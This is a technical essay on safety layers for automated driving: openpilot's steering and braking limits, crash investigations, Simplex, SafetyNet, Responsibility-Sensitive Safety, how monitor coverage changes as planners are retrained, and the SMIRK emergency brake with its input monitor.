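The table shows the worst case, in which the planner keeps requesting the hardest possible turn. If the planner's output is wrong for only one camera frame (0.05 seconds), the car moves less than a millimetre before its sideways acceleration is back to zero. It is then still drifting sideways at about one centimetre per second, which later commands can easily correct. Such limits therefore suppress brief flips almost completely. Uber's one-second hold also suppressed them, but it withheld the response altogether, whereas a limiter lets the car start responding at once, which is useful when the sudden command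 is correct.

### The driver's part

If a flip lasts longer, the driver has to correct it. A surprised driver typically needs about 1.5 seconds to respond, and by then the car in the example is well into the next lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel can feel it turn and may react sooner, but comma advertises "hands free driving".

Even a one-second reaction would be too slow in this worst case. After one second, the car is moving sideways at 2.1 m/s, and if the driver then steers back at 3 m/s², it travels another 0.7 metres before the drift stops. The car drifts 1.5 metres in total, but only 0.9 metres were free. To stay in the lane, the driver would have to start steering back within about 0.8 seconds.

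The limits are more convincing as a guarantee that the driver can physically overrule the car than that the driver will have time to do so. In 2018, comma required that a driver should need less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the steering wheel to correct openpilot's steering. The company's present rule is that the car must not change its path "too quickly for the driver to safely react". A change of one metre in 0.9 seconds satisfies that rule only if the driver is already watching the road and ready to steer.

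Drivers become less ready to intervene as the system improves. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on systems that drive under human supervision, calls it unreasonable to expect people to react instantly to rare misbehaviour, because they stop paying attention when the automation usually works. This also affects safety analysis under ISO 26262, which rates a hazard partly by how easily the driver can control it. Monkhouse argues in a thesis on automated driving that engineers need to re-examine this notion of controllability when a driver and a system share control.

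comma tries to keep drivers attentive with a camera that watches them. If they look away, the device gives escalating warnings, and drivers who ignore these may lose access to openpilot for a while. In 2026, the company introduced a monitoring network that recognises phones better. On 71 devices that it compared before and after the change, phone use with openpilot on fell significantly. This is encouraging, though comma measured phone use with the new network itself, and less phone use does not prove faster reactions. The company acknowledges that the camera cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver, and *Safety* describes driver alertness as "necessary, but not sufficient".

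### What tighter limits cost

A developer could give the driver more time by tightening the limits, but the tighter limits would also apply in a real emergency. The next table shows how long the car would need to move two metres sideways to avoid an obstacle if both caps in the example were scaled up or down.

| Caps on sideways acceleration and jerk | Movement 1 s after a flip | Time to swerve 2 m | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
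|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² and 2.5 m/s³ | 0.4 m | 1.9 s | 58 m |
| 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 0.8 m | 1.4 s | 43 m |
| 6 m/s² and 10 m/s³ | 1.6 m | 1.1 s | 33 m |

Halving the caps keeps the car in its lane for the first second after a flip, but the car then needs 15 metres more distance to avoid an obstacle. openpilot loses little capability as a result, because comma already warns that the system may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or other obstacles. A driverless car has to make such manoeuvres itself, so its developers cannot simply copy these limits. They need a way to tell necessary swerves from needless ones, for example by checking the whole trajectory against the surroundings.

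For openpilot, the limit on braking matters more. At 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 129 metres to stop, twice as far as at 7 m/s². If openpilot starts braking only 75 metres from a stationary vehicle, the car will reach it at 19 m/s. *Limitations* lists situations that require abrupt braking among those that openpilot may not handle. The roadmap in *opendbc* includes automatic emergency braking as a longer-term goal.

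The same cap makes phantom braking milder. A car that brakes needlessly at 3.5 m/s² loses at most 12 mph in the 1.5 seconds before its driver presses the accelerator, a smaller drop than some Tesla owners reported. If the driver does not respond, the car can still stop in its lane in about nine seconds.

Tesla also limits how fast Autopilot can turn the steering wheel. Tessie's *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated* describes an alert that appears when Autopilot requests a faster turn than the car allows, which can happen on sharp bends at high speed. The car then temporarily restricts Autopilot. The limit protects against violent steering commands, but the restriction may leave the driver to do more of the steering in the middle of a bend.

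Limits on commands also cannot supply a missing command. If a planner switches from braking to cruising, it requests less force, so the limits allow the change. comma argues that, in a supervised system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver acts instead. On a bend that requires 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car that suddenly stops steering will be a metre off its path after one second. comma recognised this problem in 2018, when it required that drivers have at least a second to respond to a sudden loss of steering in a turn.

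### Five crashes into slow or stationary vehicles

Crashes have since tested this reliance on the driver. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened investigation PE26007 on 21 September 2026, covering an estimated 30,000 comma devices. In all five crashes, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Three people died and 11 were injured. NHTSA's early view was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The agency also quoted comma's promise of hands-free driving, which is in tension with the company's requirement that drivers stay alert.

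One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 appears to have hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot made by outside developers.

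comma sets conditions for such versions. Developers must not weaken the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and braking, and if they change the safety code, it must still pass the full set of tests. comma bans developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers. However, anyone can build panda software without the normal restrictions. None of the published accounts of the Louisiana crash describes a change to the safety code, so FrogPilot's involvement is not evidence that the limits were missing.

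It is also uncertain what openpilot was doing in each crash. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. On some models, openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's cruise control handles following and braking. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but this does not establish who or what controlled the brakes.

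comma's home page counts more than 414 million miles driven, but dividing the five crashes by that figure would not give a reliable crash rate. NHTSA found them through crash reports, a consumer complaint and enquiries to police, and may have missed others.

The logs could show whether the braking limit contributed to a crash. If openpilot was braking at its maximum before impact, a higher limit might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. If it never braked, it either failed to detect the vehicle or failed to respond to it, and changing the limit would have made no difference.

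## A rule-based checker over a learned planner: SafetyNet

A checker tests the whole trajectory against the road, the traffic rules and the other road users, so it can treat a swerve round a fallen ladder differently from a swerve when nothing is in the way. The limits in openpilot apply to single commands and can't make this distinction.

The idea behind such checkers is older than learned planners. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes pairing a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, a design known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

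Sorting a list is the easiest case. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always right, even if nobody understands the fast program.

Checking the output works for sorting because "sorted" has a complete definition and a wrong answer does no harm before it is checked. Driving has no such definition, and the car keeps moving while the software decides. Simplex therefore uses a different condition for controllers, letting the complex one act only while the simple one could still recover.

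Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and an obstacle blocks the road. From 20 m/s, the car needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If the software decides ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car might travel 2.0 metres before the next decision and then need 34.0 metres to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over when the obstacle is 36 metres away, whatever the complex one outputs.

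If the car starts in a recoverable state and the software applies this condition at every step, the car's state stays recoverable. This holds regardless of why the complex controller chose its command. Salay and Czarnecki's version of Simplex switches when the learned component reports low confidence, whereas Sha's condition depends on the state of the car.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies nearly the same condition to driving near areas hidden from the car's sensors. The car follows a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever other road users may have moved by then. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it found one step earlier. Safety is guaranteed only if the car starts in a safe state and the calculation never underestimates where others could go. In practice the method assumes that other road users obey traffic rules,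 so a driver who runs a red light can break the guarantee.

A change to a dangerous decision, such as accelerating at an obstacle, triggers the switch in time, but a change to hard braking doesn't trigger it, because a car that has slowed down can stop even more easily.

### How SafetyNet checks a trajectory

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) puts a checker over a learned planner. The team, at Toyota's Woven Planet, drove a car with the combined system through San Francisco. The planner receives the perception system's list of road users rather than camera images, along with a map, the traffic lights and the route, and it outputs a trajectory. It learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving.

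Every trajectory then goes through a set of rules, which the developers call the fallback layer. The layer makes three groups of checks:

- **Feasibility.** Jerk, acceleration, curvature and the rate of steering must stay within limits that the developers took from tests of the real car. They usually set the limits for jerk and acceleration tighter than the car needs, for comfort.
- **Legality.** The trajectory must not run a stop sign or a red light, take another road user's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
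- **Collision.** The car's planned positions must not overlap the positions that a separate prediction module forecasts for other road users. The layer also checks the distance to them, the time gap and the time to collision.

The car follows the planner's trajectory if it passes every check. Otherwise, the layer generates alternatives along the lane, which hold the current speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the closest remaining one to the planner's trajectory.

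Suppose the planner plans to continue at 10 m/s although a bus is pulling out. Its planned positions after one, two and three seconds are 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead. Dropping back behind the bus would put the car at 9, 16 and 22 metres, and an emergency stop at 7.5, 10 and 10. Dropping back is √(1² + 4² + 8²) = 9.0 from the planner's trajectory and the emergency stop is √(2.5² + 10² + 20²) = 22.5, so the car takes the closer option and drops back.

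Choosing the permitted trajectory closest to the planner's keeps most corrections mild. This works well when the planner chose the right maneuver but its trajectory breaks a rule. After a flip in the planner's decision, the maneuver itself may be wrong, and the closest permitted trajectory then preserves as much of the mistake as the rules allow.

The layer checks only whether the current trajectory looks safe. Unlike Simplex, it does not guarantee that a safe alternative will still exist if the forecasts turn out to be wrong a moment later.

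### What the fallback layer changed

Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner with and without the layer on 80 hours of recorded driving that it had not trained on. They split the recordings into 25-second scenes and simulated the car's movement in each one. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Definition | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|---|
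| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road user, obstacle or road boundary | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | Less than 25 cm from a road user, 1.5 s from a collision or 1 s behind another vehicle | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | More than 5 m/s slower than the human driver, and behind that driver's position | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95%, to one every 217 miles. That is still far too many for a driverless car, although the definition of a collision includes near-contacts that would leave no scratch.

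The most interesting result for flips is the drop in discomfort braking. Vitelli and colleagues do not explain it, but the jerk limit probably accounts for much of it. A plan that switches suddenly from cruising to hard braking fails the feasibility check, and the layer can replace it with a gentler one without establishing whether the braking was necessary. But the same limit applies to the layer's own emergency stops, so tightening it for comfort also delays necessary braking, as Uber's jerk limit did in Tempe.

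A needless stop in which the braking builds up gradually passes all three groups of checks unless another vehicle is close behind. In that case, the vehicle's predicted position may overlap the braking car's, and the layer could then reject the stop. The simulation results include no separate figure for such cases. The other simulated vehicles slow down to avoid collisions, so most needless slowing would appear only as passiveness, which rose by 29.5%. Vitelli and colleagues accept this increase to reduce collisions.

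The planner's most common mistakes were cutting corners, not accounting enough for the size of large vehicles, and sometimes failing to yield at traffic lights. These are consistent errors that a rule can describe, and they are not obviously sudden changes of decision either. The 95% therefore measures how well the layer catches this planner's mistakes in general. Its success against sudden changes could be higher or lower.

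The car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for 7.9% of the driving time. Nobody reported how many of its interventions were necessary, so the figure could reflect frequent planner errors or frequent unnecessary interventions.

The 150-mile drive is good evidence that the system can handle real traffic, but it is too short to confirm the collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a drive of that length would have 0.7 collisions on average and about a 50% chance of none.

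### A failure that passed every check

Vitelli and colleagues also report a simulated case in which the layer failed. The planner brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. The layer allowed this because no rule limited how near the car could come to a lane boundary. Then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

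Every earlier trajectory had passed the check because the forecast placed the oncoming vehicle somewhere else. A Simplex condition would have required each trajectory to leave a way out even if the forecast was wrong, so it could have rejected the move towards the line while there was still room. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing boundary rule and to a layer that doesn't fully allow for uncertainty in its predictions.

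That uncertainty matters more because the planner and the layer depend on the same perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the planner keeps driving and the layer predicts no collision. This is a common-cause failure, which is why some designs give the checker its own sensors.

A collision check also needs accurate predictions of where a detected pedestrian will go. Uber's software detected the woman in Tempe but mispredicted her path, so a check based on its predictions would have passed the car's plan until the last moments.

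The layer's decision can also flip. If a rule requires a gap of one second and the measured gap wavers between 0.98 and 1.02 seconds, the layer will alternately reject and accept the planner's trajectory. Choosing the closest alternative reduces the effect, because the car then usually switches between two similar trajectories.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker can avoid relying on a forecast if it assumes the worst that another driver could reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead:

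d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the one in front. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

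Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 25 + 1 = 26 metres and reaches 27 m/s. It then needs another 27² / 8 = 91 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25² / 16 = 39 metres. The required distance is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 metres.

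A car that is closer than this must begin what RSS calls the proper response. It may still accelerate at up to a during the response time, but then must brake at b_min or harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions under its assumptions. This guarantee holds however erratic the planner is, provided the checker measures the speeds and the distance correctly and the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

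At 25 m/s, this protection requires a gap of 78 metres, or more than three seconds, whereas the two-second gap that many driving instructors recommend is 50 metres. More than half of the 78 metres comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both brake at 8 m/s², the rule requires only 32 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, gives the same example values as the 78-metre case except for a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap to 50 metres.

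The designer has to choose these values, partly based on what kind of driving people will accept. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car could assume every vehicle it follows can brake like a race car. This would be safe, but it would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. If the vehicle in front can brake at 12 m/s², the distance in the example grows to 91 metres.

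*AutoAgent0* (2026) used an RSS rule with the same four values as the worked example to supervise a learned planner called SparseDriveV2. On 160 simulated routes, half with unusual hazards, the share completed without a serious infraction fell from 63.8% to 55.6% with the rule. A broader driving score, which also credits partly completed routes, rose from 66.7 to 69.5. These results don't isolate the effect of RSS, because the car braked as the rule required only if the resulting trajectory also scored better than the planner's. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the braking trajectory scored worse, so the car followed the planner's and hit them.

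### Why RSS permits needless braking

RSS requires a minimum level of braking when a car is too close to the one ahead, but sets no comparable limit on braking when the road is clear. *Slow Down, Move Over* summarises the rule as allowing a car at a safe distance to accelerate or brake in any way within its maximum values. A car that suddenly switches from cruising to braking at 8 m/s² on an empty motorway therefore doesn't violate RSS.

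Under the rule, the car behind is responsible for avoiding a collision, and it should have kept enough distance for this event. If it follows RSS at 25 m/s, it is 78 metres back and can stop in time. A driver following one second behind at the same speed has only 25 metres. If that driver takes a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², the two cars collide at a relative speed of about 15 m/s (34 mph).

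This division of responsibility is deliberate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car cannot avoid every accident, because others can always drive into it, but that it should never cause one. They also want RSS to allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses people and blocks traffic. However, real drivers do not keep the RSS distance, which would prevent all rear-end collisions if everyone kept it.

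To argue that simulation cannot prove a planner safe, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a new planner that, with probability one in 100 million, "performs a weird action that confuses human drivers". Braking for no reason is such an action, but their rule for following another car would allow it.

### Coverage when the planner keeps learning

Checkers also appeal to developers because they seem to make testing feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Changing one line of the planning code would restart the count, and so would each retraining of a learned planner.

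A shortcut is to test the planner and the checker separately. Suppose the planner produces one dangerous output per 1,000 km and the checker catches 99% of dangerous outputs. The car should then crash once per 100,000 km. After retraining, the developer would measure the planner's new rate and reuse the checker's 99% catch rate.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory, because coverage, the share of dangerous outputs that the checker catches, depends on which mistakes the planner makes. Suppose a planner causes 100 dangerous situations and the checker resolves 90 of them. After more training the planner causes only 20, but the 80 that disappeared were all ones the checker could resolve, so it resolves only 10 of those that remain. Coverage has dropped from 90% to 50%, and there are still 10 crashes. A developer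 who reused the old coverage figure would have expected two. If training also added a few situations that the checker can't resolve, there would be more crashes than before, even though the planner caused fewer dangerous situations.

Vitelli and colleagues found that, with the fallback layer on, collisions were close to zero whether the planner had trained on 5 hours of driving or 300. They conclude that developers can safely deploy even immature planners, trained on less than 50 hours.

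Terrosi and colleagues tested the question with a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was ordinary code with its own lidar. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked if the car was about to come too close to them.

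Each version of the driver attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. Every trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. To see whether the monitor would have prevented a crash, the researchers replayed the trip with the same driving commands and enabled the monitor's emergency brake for the last two seconds before the crash. The table gives the results for two of the traffic levels, in crashes per kilometre.

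| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Normal traffic: coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Normal traffic: crashes with monitor | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Twice the vehicles: coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
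| Twice the vehicles: crashes with monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

In normal traffic, C5 crashed 42% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, and about as often when both did. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, compared with 0.154 for C2. Anyone who assumed that C2's coverage still applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

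These drivers were so poor that even C5 crashed about every three kilometres in normal traffic, and the study follows a single course of training, so nobody should apply its percentages to a real car. The replays also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, because its braking took effect only when a crash was already coming. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, and it is convincing as such, because C5 with the monitor did worse than C2 with the monitor at all four levels of traffic.

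SafetyNet's results are compatible with this. Without the fallback layer, the planners that had trained for less than 50 hours collided much more often than the one that had trained for 300. If adding the layer brought collisions near zero for all of them, it must have caught a smaller share of mistakes as the planner improved, though the combination may never have become noticeably less safe. Crude mistakes, such as driving off the road, are the easiest to write rules for, so an immature planner is the easiest kind to protect. The layer's success with immature planners therefore offers little reassurance about a mature one, whose few remaining failures may be those nobody wrote a rule for.

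Flips into needless braking belong to that group. Retraining may remove thousands of clumsy trajectories without changing these flips, which would then make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the planner and the monitor together after every change to the planner. Doing so gives up most of the saving that made the shortcut attractive.

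### Newer checkers for end-to-end models

The planner in SafetyNet already received a list of objects, which the checker could also use. If an end-to-end model doesn't produce such a list, its checker has to build one. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a checker and a fallback driver to three end-to-end models. A separate network turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings, and the checker projects everyone's movement three seconds ahead. To allow for errors, it enlarges the other vehicles to as much as twice their size.

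Argus takes control only after detecting a hazard in most of the last five frames (a quarter of a second at the simulator's 20 frames a second) and returns it after 20 clear frames in a row (one second). This is a confirmation filter like Uber's, but much shorter. On ten test routes, Argus caught every hazard when it acted on a single frame, but 70% of its takeovers were unnecessary. With a five-frame window, it still caught every hazard, and the unnecessary share fell to a third. With a ten-frame window, it missed half the hazards. Ten routes contain few hazards, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern fits what happened in Tempe.

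Over the full set of 240 routes, Argus took over before 94% of the violations and prevented about 64% of them, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, it cut collisions per kilometre by only about half. With the UniAD model, for example, they fell from 10.7 to 4.9. Detecting a hazard is evidently much easier than getting out of it. Perfect information about the surroundings lowered the rate only slightly further, to 3.9 collisions per kilometre, so most of the remaining collisions were not caused by errors in the checker's perception.

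Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the car stays safe if its perception and the model of its motion are accurate. The fallback driver's formula for following distance assumes braking of 20 m/s², more than twice what the dry road in Tempe allowed, so the proof would not apply to a real car with those settings.

Under one rule in Argus, the checker treats a stop as a hazard if no stop sign or red light requires it, and the fallback driver then looks for a way to continue. With UniAD, such stops fell from 2.3 to 0.6 per kilometre. The rule applies only once the car has almost stopped, so it cannot prevent sudden braking, but it could shorten the time a car spends stationary in a traffic lane.

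*AutoAgent0* shows more clearly what each part of a checker contributes. It supervises existing planners using its own detector and a rule-based score for each trajectory. On 200 simulated routes, SparseDriveV2 alone had 0.445 collisions per route and a success rate of 63.4%. Braking instead of following low-scoring trajectories cut collisions to 0.095, but success also fell slightly, to 60.0%, because many cars that no longer crashed stopped instead. Better detection raised success to 74.0% and lowered collisions to 0.050. Also letting a vision-language model choose ways around obstacles raised success to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145. The model takes nearly five seconds to respond, so it can get a stuck car moving but is too slow to help in an emergency.

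The developers also varied the score a trajectory needs in order to pass, using 34 of the routes.

| Score needed to pass | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but more than a third of the cars never arrived. The trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the destination is clear, but the best setting is uncertain because 0.029 represents one collision and 0.059 represents two.

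The full system helped weak planners most, as Terrosi and colleagues' argument would suggest. It removed 54% of UniAD's unsuccessful routes and 55% of SparseDriveV2's, but only 35% of BridgeDrive's, the best of the three planners. BridgeDrive may also have benefited less because *AutoAgent0* uses an extended version of BridgeDrive's detector, so the planner and its checker could have missed some of the same objects.

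A checker that compares several trajectories can switch to another one instead of just braking. *Mosaic* (2026) runs a learned planner and a rule-based one side by side, and if the preferred plan fails a collision check, the car takes the next best. It records which planner failed and why, which gives engineers some of the traceability that a learned planner lacks. *AutoAgent0* ranks SparseDriveV2's 30 best candidates by its own score, so it could in principle replace a needless stop with a plan that keeps the car moving.

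Whether it would do so depends on the details of the score. For a trajectory that hits nothing and stays on the road, the score is

(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Standing still for no reason earns nothing for progress and full marks otherwise, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. That is enough to pass at 0.43, but a plan that keeps moving scores higher and wins. A threshold of 0.60 would reject a plan to stand still, whether the road is empty or a pedestrian is crossing, but the car would not necessarily move. If the system then finds no acceptable way on, it brakes, and this fallback does not have to reach the threshold.

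At higher speeds, the two plans get the same score. A plan gets full marks for progress if it averages at least 5 m/s, or 20 metres over its four seconds. A car that brakes from 25 m/s at 8 m/s² travels 39 metres before it stops. If nobody is close behind, this emergency stop on an empty road scores a perfect 1.0, as driving on does.

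## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: the SMIRK emergency brake

A needless stop on a clear road can pass every test of the trajectory, so some designers also test the input. An input monitor estimates how closely the current camera image resembles the network's training images. If the resemblance is poor, the system stops relying on the network, because the network is more likely to be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on.

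*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an emergency brake built around such a monitor that stops the car for pedestrians on country roads. The developers published its code, its 185 GB of images and its full safety argument. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK starts with radar. Ordinary code divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, SMIRK uses the camera. At 70 km/h, the highest speed it allows for, four seconds corresponds to 78 metres.

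A version of YOLOv5, a widely used neural-network detector, searches the latest image for pedestrians and gives each candidate a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK keeps candidates that score above 0.448. The input monitor then tests whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules discard impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a candidate passes all these tests, SMIRK brakes as hard as the car can.

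Braking therefore requires several components to agree, even though this means more missed hazards. Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than "ghost braking", their term for braking when no pedestrian is in danger. They accepted more misses because the driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian but, they assumed, would have no chance to counteract ghost braking. That assumption is debatable, since most Tesla owners who reported phantom braking could end it with the accelerator, though their cars did not usually brake at full force.

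The radar condition blocks one kind of flip completely. A shadow on an empty road returns no radar echo, so SMIRK never runs the network on it. The monitor runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot start it. It therefore cannot correct the error if the network suddenly stops recognising a real pedestrian.

### From reconstruction error to a verdict

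The monitor is an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The first compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and the second rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Because the compressed version is so small, the networks learn a way of compressing that suits the training images. It works less well for other things, so an unfamiliar object comes out distorted.

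If the image has N values xᵢ and the reconstruction has values rᵢ, the score is the mean squared difference:

s = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects the image if s exceeds 0.004. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a reconstruction off by 0.05 at every pixel scores 0.0025 and passes, while one off by 0.1 scores 0.01 and fails.

The developers set the threshold using images held back from training, some of which showed cylinders as examples of unfamiliar objects. They chose a value at which the monitor would reject roughly as many images as there were cylinders. This doesn't ensure that the monitor rejects the right images. For example, if there were 60 images of cylinders and the monitor rejected 60 images, including ten of pedestrians, it would accept ten images of cylinders.

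When the monitor compared every pixel in the image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road barely changed the score because most of the score came from the background. The monitor now compares only the area around the detected pedestrian, stretched to a standard shape. At close range, cylinders and pedestrians still had similar scores, so SMIRK switches the monitor off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

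Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly from then on. This prevents the system from alternating between accepting and rejecting the same object, but it makes a single wrong rejection more serious. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in each frame, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in four seconds at ten frames a second would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

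### What the monitor gained and lost

The detector was tested with and without the monitor on two sets of simulated images. The developers used the internal set during development. Engineers from another company ran the tests on the verification set, which had not been used in development.

| Test | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal set: false detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
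| Internal set: missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Verification set: false detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Verification set: missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections in both sets. SMIRK met every limit once the monitor was added, and it rejected every cone, sphere, cube and pyramid. The percentages make the gain in safety look larger than it is, because about half of the detector's 330 false detections in the verification set were children it had outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct.

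The monitor barely affected detection on the internal set, but it increased missed pedestrians 18-fold on the verification set. Borg and colleagues' results for separate groups of pedestrians suggest why. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of men, and the only man in the verification set was a construction worker. The autoencoder had trained on three people: a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. The monitor apparently worked as intended by rejecting someone who looked unlike the training data, but an emergency brake should recognise a person working on the road.

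An input monitor cannot distinguish harmless unfamiliar inputs from dangerous ones. SMIRK does not brake in either case, so it gives less protection to groups of people who are poorly represented in its training data.

The developers then tested the complete system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and prevented 23 collisions. The other two drives ended in collisions because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 drives towards a cone or similar shape, or in repeats of those drives with speeds and distances varied by up to 10%.

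These results apply to a very simple simulated setting, a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on both sides, in daylight and fine weather. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly changes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity particularly limits the evidence about ghost braking, because the simulation contains only what someone has put there. Real country roads also have objects such as gateposts, scarecrows and election posters.

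### The argument for safety

The developers set out their argument with AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage supplies a template that breaks a claim into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with evidence. SMIRK's safety case uses 34 documents, data sets and other items.

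| Stage | What the developer must show | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the component must do, and where | Two hazards and a description of the road conditions |
| Requirements | That measurable limits address the hazards | The limits on misses and false detections, after formal review |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Scripts for 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with shapes |
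| Learning | That the choice of network and settings is sound | A development log and the internal tests |
| Verification | That the limits hold on data the developers did not use | The tests by separate engineers |
| Deployment | That the limits still hold in the complete system | Simulated drives and a log of known errors |

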